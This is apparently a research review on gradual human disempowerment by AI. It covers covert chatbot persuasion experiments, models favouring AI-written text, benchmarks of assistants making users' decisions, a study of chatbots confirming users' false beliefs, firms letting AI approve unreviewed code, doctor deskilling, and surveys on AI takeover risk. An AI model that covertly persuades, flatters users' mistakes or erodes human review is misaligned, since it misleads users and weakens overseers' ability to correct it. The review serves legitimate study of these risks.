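Covert persuasion also had a commercial drawback. Participants who received it rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they used it about as much as the other participants during the experiment. A company that used more aggressive covert persuasion would be easier to detect.

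These results suggest that one company is less likely to be able to quietly redirect public opinion by adding an instruction to its chatbot, though a one-point shift could still decide a close election. They are weaker evidence about the cultural influence involved in gradual disempowerment, because the comparison group also used a chatbot. For example, if all assistants nudged their users towards convenience over privacy, both groups would shift together and the experiment would show no difference.

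### Do AI systems favour AI-written text?

As firms let AI choose suppliers or screen applicants, a preference for AI-written text could disadvantage people without anyone intending it. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for this preference. The models chose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a language model. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each pair appeared in both orders because some models tended to pick whichever text came first. One of the researchers, Jan Kulveit, is also the lead author of the paper on gradual disempowerment.

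The table shows how often models and human judges chose the AI-written version when GPT-4 had written it.

| | Language models | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | 89% | 36% |
| Paper abstracts | 78% | 61% |
| Film summaries | 70% | 58% |

When the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the text, the gap was smaller for papers and disappeared for films. The human figures come from only 13 research assistants, so they are a rough baseline.

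AI-written descriptions might be better than human-written ones, so Laurito and colleagues count as bias only the amount by which models favour them more than people do. In *Reply to Yu et al*, their response to a published critique, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) agreed that the comparison needed more, and more varied, human judges. They also argued that if AI text is better only at persuading other AI systems, that is the danger they set out to study.

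Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the same data to test whether each model favoured its own writing in particular. The extra preference was about 2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance, although the analysis would almost certainly have detected a 5-point preference. The models seem to share a general preference for AI-written text. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so has a commercial interest in the question, but the underlying counts are public.

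If AI models shared a taste for AI writing, a human writer would struggle to avoid it by finding a buyer who used a different model. But help from almost any good model might satisfy all the buyers. Laurito and colleagues compare the price of this help to a "gate tax" that people would pay to compete. They would lose money but keep their place in the market. In a more speculative scenario, only AI agents or companies with their own models could use the best AI writing, and they would increasingly trade with one another, as in Critch and Russell's production web.

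The five models all date from 2024 or earlier, and later evidence on self-preference is mixed. Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang found that models used in hiring may systematically prefer résumés they generated themselves (as described by the University of Maryland's Smith School, 2026). But Żatuchin cites a 2026 study in which 20 AI judges compared answers of equal quality. Eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other answer.

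### Do assistants support their users' judgment?

AI assistants could slow the loss of human influence if they helped people to think for themselves. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models for behaviour that supports human agency, which it defines as a person's capacity to shape the future deliberately through their actions. One AI model wrote 3,000 requests from imaginary users, and another scored the replies. The table gives the average scores across all 25 models.

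| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Asks clarifying questions | Leaves out a crucial fact | 24.2% |
| Avoids manipulating values | Puts an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, above money | 42.1% |
| Corrects misinformation | Includes one false statement in a paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defers important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
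| Encourages learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintains social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

A typical reply to someone facing a major decision expressed some hesitation and then recommended what to do. When users asked for guidance without the answer, most models explained the steps and gave the answer anyway.

Newer models were not consistently better. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude 4.1 Opus, among the newest in the test, scored between 62% and 81% on asking clarifying questions, while 12 older models scored below 10%. But scores on social boundaries fell from around 90% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models to between 12% and 24% for its Claude 4 models. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that developers cannot count on general progress to increase models' support for human agency.

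Some of the scoring is debatable. Someone who asks an assistant to choose between two jobs may have deliberately delegated the choice, yet the assistant loses points for choosing. When 468 people rated 900 of the replies, they often disagreed, and the AI scorer matched their average rating better than individual raters did. The researchers advise against using the results as a ranking.

Each test also consists of a single message from a fictional user. It can show that an assistant offers to make a decision, but not whether real people follow the advice or later regret doing so. An analysis of 1.5 million real conversations can address those questions more directly.

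### From individuals to institutions

An organisation can correct mistakes that its members miss, because it has second reviewers, auditors and customers who complain. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants missed 69% of the errors that required an understanding of the rules. If five such people checked each figure independently, all five would miss an error only about 16% of the time. But if none of them knew the rule, five reviewers would do little better than one. An organisation can also do worse than its members, for instance by promoting the staff who approve cases fastest. Experiments on individuals therefore do not show whether institutions will lose the ability to correct themselves.

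In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Glickman and Sharot asked participants to decide whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then passed the judgments along a chain. A small human bias grew when the judgments passed through an AI system and back to people, but not when they passed only between people. The experiment showed how people and machines can reinforce an error, but it included no manager or auditor responsible for finding the error and retraining the system.

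A closer test would assign whole organisations at random. Suppose a national agency has 90 offices that decide benefit claims. Thirty continue without AI. In another 30, staff make their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. In the last 30, the AI's decision takes effect unless someone overrides it. The experiment runs for two years, with tests before it starts and every six months while it runs.

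In one test, the agency changes a rule on who qualifies, and researchers count the days until each office's decisions follow the new rule. In another, they add fictional claims that expose a repeated error. They record whether a clerk catches the error and, more importantly, whether the office changes its procedures so that the error stops. The agency also switches the AI off for a week to see how well each office manages without it. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024) describes a small precedent for this last test, in which 78 experienced annotators labelled videos. Two of the three groups had AI help in the first part, and then all three worked without it.

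The same experiment could examine competitive erosion. In half of the offices, managers would choose how many human reviewers to keep, and their budgets would depend on how many claims they completed. If those managers cut reviewers and their offices then took longer to adopt new rules or stop repeated errors, the result would link competitive pressure to a loss of institutional control.

Such an experiment would be much less sensitive than one with thousands of individuals. With 30 offices in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, unless measurements from before the AI arrived made the comparison more precise. It could miss a small annual decline that would become serious after 20 years.

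If the offices that relied most on AI still adopted new rules and fixed errors as quickly as the others, that would be evidence against a rapid loss of control through delegation. If they became much slower, the agency could still remove the AI and send in trained staff from elsewhere. The experiment could not show what would happen if the agency, its auditors and the courts all depended on similar systems.

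## What records of AI in use show

Payrolls, software archives and chat logs already record what happens when people hand work and decisions to AI. These records are weaker evidence of what AI caused than experiments are, because AI use was not assigned at random. But they cover far more people, often over longer periods, and some cover whole companies.

### The indicators Kulveit and colleagues proposed

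Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking human influence separately in the economy, culture and the state. Their indicators include AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, the share of widely consumed content created by AI, and AI's role in legal processes, policymaking and security forces. Few of these have a standard measure, and the closest available figures usually measure something else.

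National accounts divide income mainly between workers and the owners of capital, but Kulveit and colleagues would count AI as a separate category. If an AI system takes over a clerk's work, the income from that work is counted as profit for the firm that uses the system or the company that sells it. Under the 2025 revision of the international standard for national accounts, countries are asked to list AI separately within software investment, but this measures spending on AI rather than its output. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software made up about 4% of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but 92% of its growth. Much of that money went into data centres for AI. An economy can grow by building AI while people still do almost all the work, so the share of growth is a poor measure of human influence.

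Surveys of companies mostly measure whether they use AI, not what part it plays in their decisions. Genre and Parpais (2026) report that 67% of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in early 2026, and that 31% of those users had already seen productivity gains. The survey counts a firm whose staff polish emails with a chatbot the same as one whose AI chooses its suppliers. Measuring AI's role in decisions would require a definition of a major decision and a log of who proposed each one, who could have stopped it and whether they did. Software companies come closest to keeping such a log, because their systems record who approves each change to a program.

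AI's share of content depends heavily on whether one counts what is produced or what people consume. In November 2025, the music service Deezer received about 50,000 fully AI-generated songs a day, which made up 34% of new uploads but only about 0.5% of listening. The marketing firm Graphite similarly estimated that AI wrote about half of new English-language web articles by late 2024, but only 14% of the articles in Google's search results. Both estimates rely on detection software, which can make mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues ask about consumption, where AI's share was still small in these two cases.

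There is no comparable figure for AI's share of lawmaking. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated from word patterns that AI had written or heavily edited about 14% of the text in United Nations press releases by late 2024, but press releases announce policy decisions already made. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest measuring the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand it. Tax codes became long and complicated well before AI, so any increase would have to be compared with the earlier trend.

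### Governments that delegate to AI

In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance that spared residents the cost of replacing stolen water meters. The councillor who proposed it, Ramiro Rosário, later revealed that ChatGPT had written it. The other councillors could read the text and reject it, as they could a lawyer's draft, so they lost little control over this law. But because they didn't know that AI had written it, they had no reason to look for the kinds of mistake that AI makes.

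Some governments plan to use AI routinely to draft laws and regulations. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates set up an office to use AI to draft laws and suggest amendments, and expected this to make lawmaking 70% faster. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. Officials keep the final decision in both cases. However, faster drafting saves little time if officials still take months to check each draft, so a government that wants speed has a reason to shorten the checking too.

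In September 2025, Albania's Prime Minister Edi Rama named an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement and said that it would take over decisions on government contracts. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for the system. Whether Diella has any real authority depends on how often officials change its decisions, which the announcement did not make clear.

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, an older case that used simple arithmetic rather than AI, shows what can happen when a government removes human checks. From 2015 to 2019 the scheme compared people's welfare payments with an average of their yearly income and demanded repayment of supposed overpayments. Staff had previously checked such cases. The method was wrong for anyone whose income varied during the year, and the government eventually agreed to refund A$721 million on 470,000 debts.

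Robodebt harmed many people, but Australians regained control of it. Recipients challenged their debts in court, journalists reported on the scheme, and the government abandoned the method. This depended on people outside the welfare agency who could work out what had gone wrong. If lawyers and judges had relied on similar software to assess the claims, the correction might have taken longer.

### What 1.5 million conversations contained

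*Who's in Charge* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot service. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. Their two coauthors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment.

The study concerns situational disempowerment, which is the extent to which a person's beliefs are inaccurate, or their value judgments and actions are out of line with their own values. It looks for three kinds of risk. Reality distortion potential arises when, for example, the AI agrees that ordinary technical glitches prove a user is under surveillance. Value judgment distortion potential arises when users let the AI make moral judgments for them, such as whether a partner's behaviour is abusive. Action distortion potential arises when users hand over to the AI actions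 that express their values. For example, some users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and how many hours to wait before sending them.

One AI model first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion. Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for each of the other two kinds was rarer but still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

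About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. The rate was under 1% for conversations about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

Even a rate as low as 0.076% would affect 76,000 conversations a day, or about 28 million a year, if a chatbot handled 100 million a day. This estimate assumes that other chatbots and their users resemble Claude and its users, which Sharma and colleagues do not expect. It also counts conversations rather than people, and one troubled person might have dozens of them.

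Very low rates are also sensitive to mistakes by the AI model that rates the conversations. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. But if it wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the reported 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues describe their results as a broad picture rather than a precise measurement.

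### Why potential is not actual harm

Sharma and colleagues compare disempowerment potential to a patient's relationship with a doctor. The doctor controls the patient's access to medicine and shapes how the patient understands the illness, so the doctor could do harm, but most patients benefit. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot to write a difficult message may know what they want to say but struggle to find the words.

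The researchers could not see users' values or what users did after a conversation ended, so they could only look for signs of harm in the conversation itself. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018%, users had taken an action that did not fit their values, such as sending an AI-written message they later regretted. The study found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgments.

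These figures could be too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it. Most users who had acted on false beliefs expressed no regret. But the figures do not show how many of these people would have believed or done the same things without AI. In the most common pattern of reality distortion, users already held a belief, asked the chatbot to confirm it, and built on that belief once the chatbot did. Measuring how much the confirmation mattered would require a comparison with similar people who did not use a chatbot.

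### More flagged conversations, and higher ratings

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise was sharpest around June 2025, though the share stayed below 10% throughout. Anthropic had released its Claude 4 models in May, but the increase continued over several months, so Sharma and colleagues doubt that the new models alone explain it.

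The mix of ratings could also have changed. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 ratings concern conversations with disempowerment potential and 500 are complaints about basic mistakes. If a better model eliminates those 500 complaints, the share with disempowerment potential rises from 2% to 4% even though those conversations haven't changed. People may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems with AI. Conversations about high-risk subjects became more common, but the rates also rose within those subjects, so the change in subjects cannot fully explain the increase.

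Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion, and to those in which they seemed to have acted on a false belief. They did so much less often than average when they had acted against their own values, probably because many regretted it. People can therefore recognise some of these harms, but only after they happen, and may never notice that a belief is false.

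Developers have often trained chatbots on people's ratings. To test how this affects disempowering answers, the researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite them and used a preference model, which predicts the answers people will like, to choose among 32 responses to each. Choosing the highest-rated responses barely changed how often they were disempowering. Training on ratings may therefore do little to correct the problem, but the test provides no evidence that it makes the problem much worse.

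A society could lose control without any of these conversations. In the hypothetical city, councillors could hold accurate beliefs and act on their own values while their decisions had less and less effect. Sharma and colleagues likewise say that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. Their study is most relevant to culture and to whether AI advisers would warn people, since an assistant that agrees with its users' mistakes can't be relied on to warn them.

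### Fewer jobs for young workers

Employment records can show whether the economy is starting to need people less. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examines payroll data on 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month up to June 2026. It ranks occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how far AI could do or speed up their tasks.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the others. This left young workers' employment in the exposed occupations 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15% a year earlier.

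Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and base pay changed little. The declines occurred mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

A study of more than 1,500 occupations in France found a similar pattern. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that permanent hiring of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the occupations most exposed to AI after November 2022 and by 7.5% in the least exposed. *Generative AI*, the summary by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, adds that the number of contracts that ended also fell. Total employment did not differ significantly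 between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

Economists disagree about how much of this AI caused. Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier US estimate of 16%, call the AI explanation flawed. Some differences between exposed and less exposed occupations appeared before ChatGPT, and the gap shrinks when researchers account for education. The effect of education could mean graduates face a weak job market for other reasons, or that AI is best at the work graduates do. The gap is larger in the payroll sample than in national surveys.

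Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and remained when they excluded technology firms and computer occupations. They still describe their findings as patterns, not estimates of AI's effect. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the update, adds that estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring now depend more on the method used. *AI and the US labour market* (Moder and Pommer, 2026) also reports a muted effect on total employment but growing evidence of harm to particular groups.

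So far, these numbers are too small to have changed households' influence over the economy. They may matter more for who can supervise AI later. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in human skills once they believe AI will soon replace those skills. A company that hires no junior accountants today may, in 15 years, have no senior accountant able to check its AI's work. The hiring data fit that prediction but would look the same if young people were learning equally useful skills in other jobs.

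### Software that fewer people check

Records from a software company show more directly how people can lose oversight of work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it takes effect.

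The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month, when about 90% of changes were labelled as AI-authored. The number of changes had tripled, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. The table shows how the share of changes receiving each kind of review shifted.

| Review received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
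| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Human review increased in total, but the amount of code that no human had reviewed increased much faster, a pattern that resembles relative disempowerment. For every 100 changes at the start, there were about 310 by the end. The number that received a written comment from a person grew by roughly two-thirds, from about 39 to 65, while the number with no human review grew about ninefold, from 11 to 99.

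The decline in human review also differs from the one Hendrycks predicts, in which people stop checking because they rarely find errors. When He and colleagues compared similar changes by the same developer in the same month, AI-authored changes were just as likely as the others to receive human review and attracted slightly more comments. Review declined because there was too much AI code and the company began to let AI review and approve some changes without human reviewers, not simply because reviewers had come to trust AI code.

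Code quality showed no sign of a sudden fall. Developers undid a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and AI-authored changes did not seem to lead to more bug fixes. These measures could miss security holes or code that becomes hard to maintain over several years. The company had also adopted AI unusually eagerly, with no limits on spending, so most companies have probably changed less.

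*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations working on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, a share that held steady throughout the period. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive contributors caused it. "Fleet operators", whose work showed the strongest signs of automation, were already getting less review than others in early 2024, before AI agents were in use. Their rate was about 50% then and later fell below 30%.

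Some developers interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that the extra volume led to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Others found that AI reviewers helped by clearing up minor problems, which let people concentrate on larger ones. The software company StrongDM has instructed its AI agents that humans must not review the code. It chose this deliberately and can reverse it as long as it still employs people who can understand the code.

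### Doctors without their AI

People's ability to take work back from AI depends partly on keeping the skill to do it. Budzyń and colleagues tested whether doctors kept that skill at four Polish centres that perform colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The centres had introduced AI that points out possible adenomas, benign tumours that can become cancerous. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

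According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, 19 experienced doctors working without AI assistance found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before AI was introduced and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The difference is 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If AI caused the drop, doctors working alone would miss adenomas in about 6 more patients out of every 100.

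The study was not randomised, so the two groups of patients might have differed, or detection might have changed with the season. Three months is also too short to show whether the doctors would recover their skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which reports a later Norwegian trial, says there is little evidence on whether AI improves or weakens doctors' skills over time.

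Patients could still be better off overall if the extra adenomas found with AI outnumber those that doctors miss without it because their skills have declined. Randomised trials suggest that AI assistance increases detection while it is in use, though some studies of routine practice cast doubt on this. Losing a skill also does not always reduce a person's control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who navigate by GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. A hospital loses control of its AI system only if it could not manage without the system when it wanted to.

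### Ordinary change or gradual disempowerment?

All these findings fit ordinary technological change. Earlier machines also reduced hiring in some occupations, made old skills rarer and took over routine checks. In the wage models, slow automation can also displace workers from some tasks while wages keep rising. The findings on code review and doctors' skills fit gradual disempowerment more closely than the employment data do, because they concern people's ability to notice mistakes and resume the work themselves. But both come from small parts of the economy, and neither shows that anyone tried to regain control and failed.

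The two explanations predict different things about what happens next:

| Area | Ordinary change | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Young workers | They find comparable work elsewhere | The gap spreads to older workers, and labour's share of income falls |
| Code review | Firms restore human review after serious failures | Firms keep cutting review after failures, because rivals do |
| Doctors' skills | Skills return after practice without AI | Hospitals can no longer manage without AI |
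| Chatbot users | Distortion declines as developers and users learn about it | Distortion spreads because users reward it |
| Government | Officials still reject or rewrite bad drafts | Officials approve drafts they cannot assess, and elections change policy less |

If employment data linked each firm's use of AI to its hiring, researchers could compare firms that adopt AI with similar firms that do not. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that this comparison would not be conclusive, because firms that choose to adopt AI may differ in other ways. Employment data would also reveal little about who makes decisions. For elections, researchers could repeat Gilens and Page's comparison of what citizens want with what governments do. The data in that study end in 2002 and so provide a baseline from before modern AI.

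Kulveit and colleagues also want to track how influence passes from one part of society to another, for instance through AI's part in lobbying. Records that link job cuts at particular companies to their later lobbying, and to the laws that followed, could show whether losses of human influence reinforce one another. Ordinary technological change need not involve such reinforcement. Separate figures on jobs, content and laws could all worsen without showing this.

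The most useful record inside organisations might be how often people overrule AI, but a falling rate could mean either that the system has improved or that officials have stopped looking for mistakes. An organisation could find out which by regularly adding a few known mistakes to the work that officials review. If they still catch nine in ten, they are overruling the system less because it needs less correction. If they catch three in ten, the organisation has lost much of its ability to correct the AI, even though it still has reviewers.

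## What experts and the public expect

Payrolls and code archives cover only what has already happened, so researchers have also asked AI experts, experienced forecasters and the public what might come next. They have rarely asked directly whether humanity will lose control of its civilisation, and most of the figures quoted on this subject come from answers to somewhat different questions.

### Two surveys from 2023

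For *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), Pew Research Center and Elon University asked 540 technology developers, business leaders, academics and activists whether AI systems in 2035 would be designed to let people "easily be in control of most tech-aided decision-making" relevant to their lives. Of those who answered, 56% said no and 44% said yes.

One respondent, who posted an answer online as *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), noted that the question could mean, among other things, whether any controllable technology would exist or whether most technology would be controllable. The respondent expected such technology to exist but doubted that people would use it, a view consistent with answering either yes or no. The question is also about design, so someone who expected a future like the hypothetical city, where the council could easily give orders to every system it owned, might have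 answered yes.

Pew and Elon recruited mainly from lists of mostly US-based experts that they had compiled during earlier studies. Pew calls the exercise nonscientific and says the results represent only the people who responded. Elon's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) later invited more than 4,000 experts to a similar exercise, but asked about human resilience, so its report does not update the 56% figure.

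*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey conducted in October 2023 for the research group AI Impacts. The 2,778 respondents had all recently published in one of six leading AI conferences or journals. Grace and colleagues asked them for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and gave randomly chosen groups different versions of the question.

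| Cause and period named in the question | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high probabilities. The last row is also hard to reconcile with the first. Failing to control advanced AI is only one way AI advances could cause this outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined, yet its median was twice as high. The 2022 survey produced the same pattern. Respondents may have given higher probabilities when the question named a cause because that made the outcome easier to imagine.

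The question also combines extinction and disempowerment, so the survey gives no separate probability for gradual disempowerment. A researcher who answered 5% might have meant a 5% chance of extinction and almost no chance of disempowerment, or the reverse. The word "similarly" seems to exclude relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off.

### Expert forecasts from 2025 and 2026

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that nobody added new safeguards against AI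 risks, and once assuming that governments and organisations took cost-effective measures.

One of the 24 risks was loss of human agency and autonomy, which covers people delegating key decisions to AI and feeling disempowered as a result. Even with cost-effective measures, the experts' average probability of catastrophe was at least 5% for every risk. Two related risks had higher averages when the experts assumed no new safeguards, at 16.6% for competition between AI developers or states (95% confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6) and 18.0% for the concentration of power (12.1 to 24.8). The experts apparently expect cost-effective measures to help more with competition, for which the average fell to 7%, than with the concentration of power, for which it fell to 11%.

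One expert put the chance of catastrophe from humans losing agency at 10% without new safeguards and still 5% with them, reasoning that cheap measures seldom address gradual disempowerment. Another expected people to lose track of millions of interacting AI agents and to depend on them too heavily to switch them off.

In this study, "catastrophic" harm included more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, and intangible harms such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. One participant objected that a year of unemployment for a million software engineers on $100,000 salaries would qualify, even if society were flourishing. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including damage to rights and democratic norms, but it had no category for a general loss of human influence. A rich and peaceful society effectively run by AI systems might therefore score low for harm.

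The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives results from May and June 2026. The table shows the experts' median forecasts. "Slow" progress means AI remains a capable assistant in 2030, and "rapid" progress means it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

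| Outcome | Experts' median |
|---|---|
| An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 62% |
| An AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity by 2100, after slow progress | 2% |
| The same catastrophe, after rapid progress | 10% |
| At least two more of the ten largest economies become authoritarian by 2040, after rapid progress | About 25% |

None of these forecasts is about humans losing control to AI. A society could suffer a deadly accident and still control its own future. The forecast about authoritarian governments comes closest because it concerns whether citizens can still control the state, but the power they lost could go to human rulers rather than AI.

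The same panel also expects large benefits. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts of over a million fewer deaths from certain diseases and a ten-year rise in life expectancy. These gains are compatible with relative disempowerment, since people could live longer and still have less say.

### Where the public disagrees with experts

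In April and May 2026 the panel considered how AI would affect Americans over the next 20 years. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 58.3% of experts thought that AI would make people better at difficult decisions. Among the public, 36.9% agreed and 39% expected people to become worse at them. Overall, 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters.

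Yet the public gave a 35% probability to the AI-driven event in the first row of the table, compared with 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. Whether the public is more worried than experts therefore depends on the question asked. Many people seem to expect AI to make ordinary life worse without expecting a disaster.

The question about difficult decisions comes close to the subject of control, but it measures skill, not authority.

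Other polls show similar unease. In a 2025 survey of 1,005 American adults, reported in The Center Square's *Elon poll*, more than half expected AI to do more harm than good over ten years to core human capacities, including people's sense of individual agency. Pew surveyed adults in 25 countries in 2025 for *How People Around the World View AI*. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 16% were more excited, and 42% felt both equally. The concerned share ranged from about half in the United States and Italy to 16% in South Korea. These answers show a general mood, but not whether people expect to lose control of their governments or economies.

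### Critch's 50% estimate

In the 2024 post *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Andrew Critch, a coauthor of *TASRA*, estimated a chance of about 35% that people would lose control of one of the earliest AGI systems and die out as a result. Critch gave a further 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AGI in a way that leads to extinction, through pollution, exhausted resources, armed conflict or all three.

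Critch describes a process similar to the production web story, with AGI doing the work, and calls it "industrial dehumanization". Critch intends work on AI for healthcare as a partial remedy, because healthcare exists to serve human bodies and so provides a continuing economic reason to look after people.

The total risk depends on what "additional" means. If the 50% covers all possible futures, the two estimates add up to an 85% chance of extinction. If it applies only when humanity survives the arrival of AGI, the total is 35% plus half of the remaining 65%, or 67.5%. A commenter on *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* also doubted that the two dangers were separate, because AI advanced enough to cause sudden extinction within a decade might leave no time for the slow version.

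The 50% figure is one researcher's belief and doesn't come from a model or a count of past cases. For the outcome to occur, people would have to cede control, fail to regain it and then die from the consequences. Someone could accept Critch's account of competition and still expect governments to act once the air became hard to breathe.

### Concern is easier to measure than probability

Surveys are good evidence that many people who know AI well are worried. Between 41% and 51% of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey, depending on how the question was worded, put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 10% or more. A survey is more informative than an open letter because it also counts people who disagree.

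Surveys can also show where groups differ. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), an earlier report on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, aims to map the full range of views among experts and the public, which little previous work had done systematically. Ezra Karger, who works at the institute, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that published probabilities give policy debates a reference point, so people can explain why they are more or less worried, even though experts and superforecasters "might both be wrong".

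These figures are much weaker evidence of how likely the outcome is. Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part. If 41% of participants gave at least a 10% chance, they make up about 6% of everyone contacted. The true share could be anywhere between 6% and 91%, depending on the views of those who didn't take part. The extremes are implausible, since the invitations described the subject only vaguely and Grace and colleagues found no sign of a large bias. Saeri and colleagues had a 20% completion rate among the invitations they could track. They also recruited some experts who had nominated themselves, and they warn that such people may be unusually concerned.

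The framing of a question can affect forecasts even more. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and others when machines could do so in every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although the two milestones are nearly the same.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked panel members what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the closest to reality, and first reported the answers as the scenarios' probabilities. But someone who was 90% sure of slow progress might answer 70% because they expected the other 30% of the panel to choose a different scenario. The institute revised its report after readers pointed this out, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

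Combining different harms in one category makes surveys hard to compare. The institute's experts gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Together these imply a roughly 16% chance of such an event by 2031. The experts in the Delphi study gave a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from dangerous AI capabilities alone, with a threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion. Part of the gap may come from comparing a median with a mean, since a few high answers can raise a mean.

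No forecast about humanity losing control has yet reached its end date, so nobody has a track record on the question. Superforecasters earned their reputation by predicting events that could be checked within a few years. A forecast of permanent loss would be hard to score even after decades, because people might still regain control.

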